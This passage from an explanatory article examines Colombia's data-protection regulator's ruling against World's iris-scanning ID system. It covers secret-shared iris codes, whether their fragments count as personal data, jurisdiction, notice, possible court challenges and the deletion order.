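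The total also shows how far the codes differ. If *d* out of *n* positions disagree, the total is *n* − 2*d*. If two codes count as a match when the share of disagreeing positions is below a limit *R*, the total must exceed (1 − 2*R*)*n*. With a limit of one third, a four-position code needs a total above 1.33, so Ana's total of 2 counts as a match.

The real system, as Bloemen and colleagues describe it, works the same way, but with codes of 12,800 positions and pieces that range from 0 to 65,535. The Orb splits each code before sending anything to the computers. Positions hidden by an eyelash count as 0, so they affect neither side of the comparison. The system checks both eyes and tries each new code in 31 slightly rotated versions to avoid missing a match. In one test it checked a batch of 32 people against about 4.2 million stored codes in just under two seconds. Two of the paper's authors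 worked at the Worldcoin Foundation, which partly funded the research. The paper is good evidence of how the system's designers meant it to work, but not of how carefully the organisations holding the pieces behave.

The real design also reveals less than the example. Its computers compare the total with the limit without ever putting the total's pieces together, then merge the results for the whole database into a single yes or no. A "yes" means that the newcomer matches someone already enrolled, but doesn't show which stored code matched.

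### Whether the pieces are personal data

The companies have a good argument about any one computer. A university that holds 5, 6, 1, 10 can learn nothing about Ana from them, however much computing power it has, because each of those numbers was equally likely whatever her eye looked like. Ordinary encryption is weaker in this respect, since anyone who obtains the key can read the file. It is hard to see how anyone could associate numbers that could have come from any eye with an identifiable person, as the definition in Law 1581 requires. Even working together, the computers produce only a yes or a no, with no name attached.

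A practical argument for the same view is that a company has less to gain from the trouble and expense of splitting a code if the split code carries all the legal duties of a readable one.

The Delegatura looked at the whole system instead. According to Radio Santa Fe, it reasoned that World ID exists to single a person out by checking that she is unique, so the data keep a "functional link" with her identification even after encryption and splitting. The law requires only a reasonable possibility of associating the information with a particular person. The Delegatura took the system's ability to recognise someone already enrolled as proof that this possibility remained. It accepted that an isolated fragment cannot reproduce the image of an iris, but still held that the fragment was personal data.

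On the codes as a whole, the SIC has the better argument. World keeps the pieces to use them together, and if they had no connection to Ana, she could enrol twice. The connection also affects her, since World refuses her a second credential if it finds a match. Someone who brought a named person to an Orb could find out from the result whether that person had enrolled before.

Ana's iris code is more like a name than a familiar face, because her iris stays much the same for life and any Orb in the world can check it against the same database. The companies could reply that recognising a person is different from knowing who she is, as when a shop assistant recognises a regular customer without learning her name, but the assistant recognises her only in that one shop.

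The protection also depends on the organisations keeping their pieces apart. In the example, any two computers can rebuild Ana's code. Twice the first computer's piece minus the second's gives 2×5 − 9 = 1, the true value of the first position, and the same calculation works for the rest. Bloemen and colleagues assume an honest majority, which with three parties means that no two of them collude. *BioBind* (2026), a paper on tying this kind of check to a credential, says that World ID's published protocol assumes "semi-honest" parties, which follow the procedure even if they are curious about the data. Bloemen and colleagues say their protocols could be adapted to withstand parties that cheat, but no protocol of this kind can stop two willing parties from pooling what they hold. Because the codes' secrecy depends partly on organisations keeping a promise, and not only on mathematics, there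 is good reason to call the method security rather than anonymity.

World's April 2024 offer to delete iris codes on request may also count against the companies. To delete Ana's code, World has to find her pieces among millions. Either something connects them to her account, so they are plainly linked to her, or she has to let an Orb scan her eye again so that the system can find them, and the scan links them to her. The SIC does not seem to have used this argument.

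The SIC's reasoning is less convincing for an organisation that holds one set of pieces and cannot get the others. On the Delegatura's view, a university in that position is apparently processing sensitive data that it cannot read. It may still be right to hold the university responsible, because somebody has to prevent the pieces from being pooled. But the published summary doesn't include that argument. In it, each piece counts as sensitive data because of what the whole system can do.

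Even if it had succeeded, the anonymity argument could not have saved the operation, because World still needed valid authorisation to photograph people's eyes. The Delegatura likewise said that cryptographic protection applied after collection does not excuse a company from its other duties. Winning on anonymity would have mattered more for the deletion order, because with the images already gone, the companies could have said that they held no personal data to delete.

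The Delegatura also described encryption and splitting as "adequate" security measures, although the order it was upholding had faulted the companies' security. The two statements are compatible if the original finding concerned the companies' paperwork. Still, the companies can fairly say that the SIC eventually approved of the method itself.

### Foreign companies and proper notice

The companies also lost on jurisdiction. The Delegatura held that Law 1581 applies to anyone who processes personal data in Colombia, even if only part of the processing takes place there and the company has no establishment, branch or formal representative in the country. World was an easy case because its Orbs were in Colombian shops. A foreign website with no devices or employees in Colombia would be a harder case, because it would be less clear where the processing happens.

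The dispute over notification was about whether the Hague Convention of 1965 applied. The convention, which Colombia adopted through Law 1073 of 2006, sets out how to deliver legal documents to someone in another country, usually through an official authority there. If it had applied, the SIC's emails to the companies might not have been enough. The Delegatura answered that the convention covers only "civil or commercial" matters, and that this was an administrative case in which a regulator was imposing a sanction. The convention does not define "civil or commercial", so there was room for argument, but a state punishing a company for breaking a public statute is very different from a commercial lawsuit.

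In any case, the SIC had already treated the companies' email replies as proof of notice. The Delegatura went further and held that the notifications had followed the administrative code. It added that the companies had seen the file, asked for evidence, presented arguments and filed appeals. Rules on notice are meant to give a party the chance to do these things, and the companies don't appear to have identified anything they were unable to do.

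They might have had more reason to complain about how officials spoke of the case while the appeal was pending. In *Formato Único Acta de Informe de Gestión*, the handover report she signed as departing superintendent on 16 April, Rusinque Urrego (2026) listed the sanction against Tools for Humanity among the SIC's results, two months before the Delegatura ruled. By her own account she had left office on 25 March, although Moss still named her as head of the SIC in July. Nothing suggests that her report influenced the ruling.

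### Whether the companies went to court

The June 2026 decision ended the case inside the SIC. The law firm Castillo Grau wrote in Marcasur that no further appeals were available "within the Colombian administrative process". The companies could still ask an administrative court to annul the two resolutions and restore their rights, through an action called *nulidad y restablecimiento del derecho*.

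Article 164 of the administrative code allows four months to file suit, counted from the day after notification. The press accounts do not give the date on which the SIC notified the companies. If it did so between 18 June, when it signed the decision, and 7 July, when it announced it, the four months ended between mid-October and early November 2026. A request for out-of-court conciliation, which claimants often have to make before suing, can suspend this period for up to three months. A suit filed in early 2027 might therefore still be in time.

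There is no public report that either company has sued or commented on the June decision. They may still have sued, since a claim can be pending in a Colombian court for some time before a journalist notices. In October 2025, by contrast, World Foundation responded to the order within days and promised to appeal.

Unlike the administrative appeal, a lawsuit would not by itself suspend the sanction. The companies would have to ask the court for a provisional suspension and persuade it that the resolutions were probably unlawful. They would also need to act before deleting the codes, which no court could restore.

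### Closure and deletion

It is unknown whether the companies have complied, as no public report confirms that the Orbs in Colombia have stopped or that anyone has certified the deletion. The news articles on the June decision appeared within days of the announcement, too early to show compliance, because the companies had a month from the date the order became final. On the most generous reading of the dates, their report was due in early August 2026.

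La Opinión's *SIC dejó en firme el cierre de Worldcoin en Colombia*, a news agency report from the day of the announcement, says that technical evidence must accompany the outside body's certificate of deletion. The closure is easier to check than the deletion, since an inspector can visit a shop and see whether it has an Orb.

In principle, deleting a split code is simple. If two of the three computers in the example erased their pieces of Ana's code, the third would have only 2, 9, 5, 6, which mean nothing on their own. The certifier would have to check at least two of the organisations holding pieces, along with their backups. The SIC's order covers all of them.

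The harder task may be finding the right codes to erase. The order covers data collected in Colombia, but World compares newcomers with people enrolled all over the world, and it is unclear whether the database records where each person enrolled. If it doesn't, the companies would need some other record, perhaps from the app or the Orbs, to identify the Colombian entries. Otherwise, they would have to delete far more than the SIC ordered.

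The SIC also has less power to make the companies delete the data than to close the operation. Neither company has a branch in Colombia, and the servers may be in several countries. The SIC can fine the companies repeatedly for ignoring its instructions, but collecting the money abroad could be difficult. The strongest pressure on them is probably commercial, because a company that sells proof of identity has reason to avoid a public finding that it kept biometric data in violation of a final order.

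### The SIC's later measures on biometrics

The SIC took up biometrics again in July 2026, this time in residential complexes, the apartment blocks and gated estates where many Colombians live. The decree's ban on making an activity conditional on sensitive data fits these complexes better than it fits World, because people can choose not to use the Orb, while residents who don't want to give a fingerprint at the gate still need to enter their homes.

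In September the SIC opened a public consultation on guidelines for validating people's identity and handling their personal data to combat impersonation, according to Pulzo's *SIC abre consulta pública para definir lineamientos de validación de identidad* (2026). When World Foundation contested the October 2025 order, it said its service protected Colombians from dangers including identity theft. The SIC evidently considers that problem real, whatever its view of World's solution. There is no evidence that the World case prompted the consultation.

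Congress may also change the underlying law. Rusinque Urrego reported in April that a bill to modernise Law 1581 had passed its first debate, and she listed getting it through the remaining stages among the SIC's challenges.
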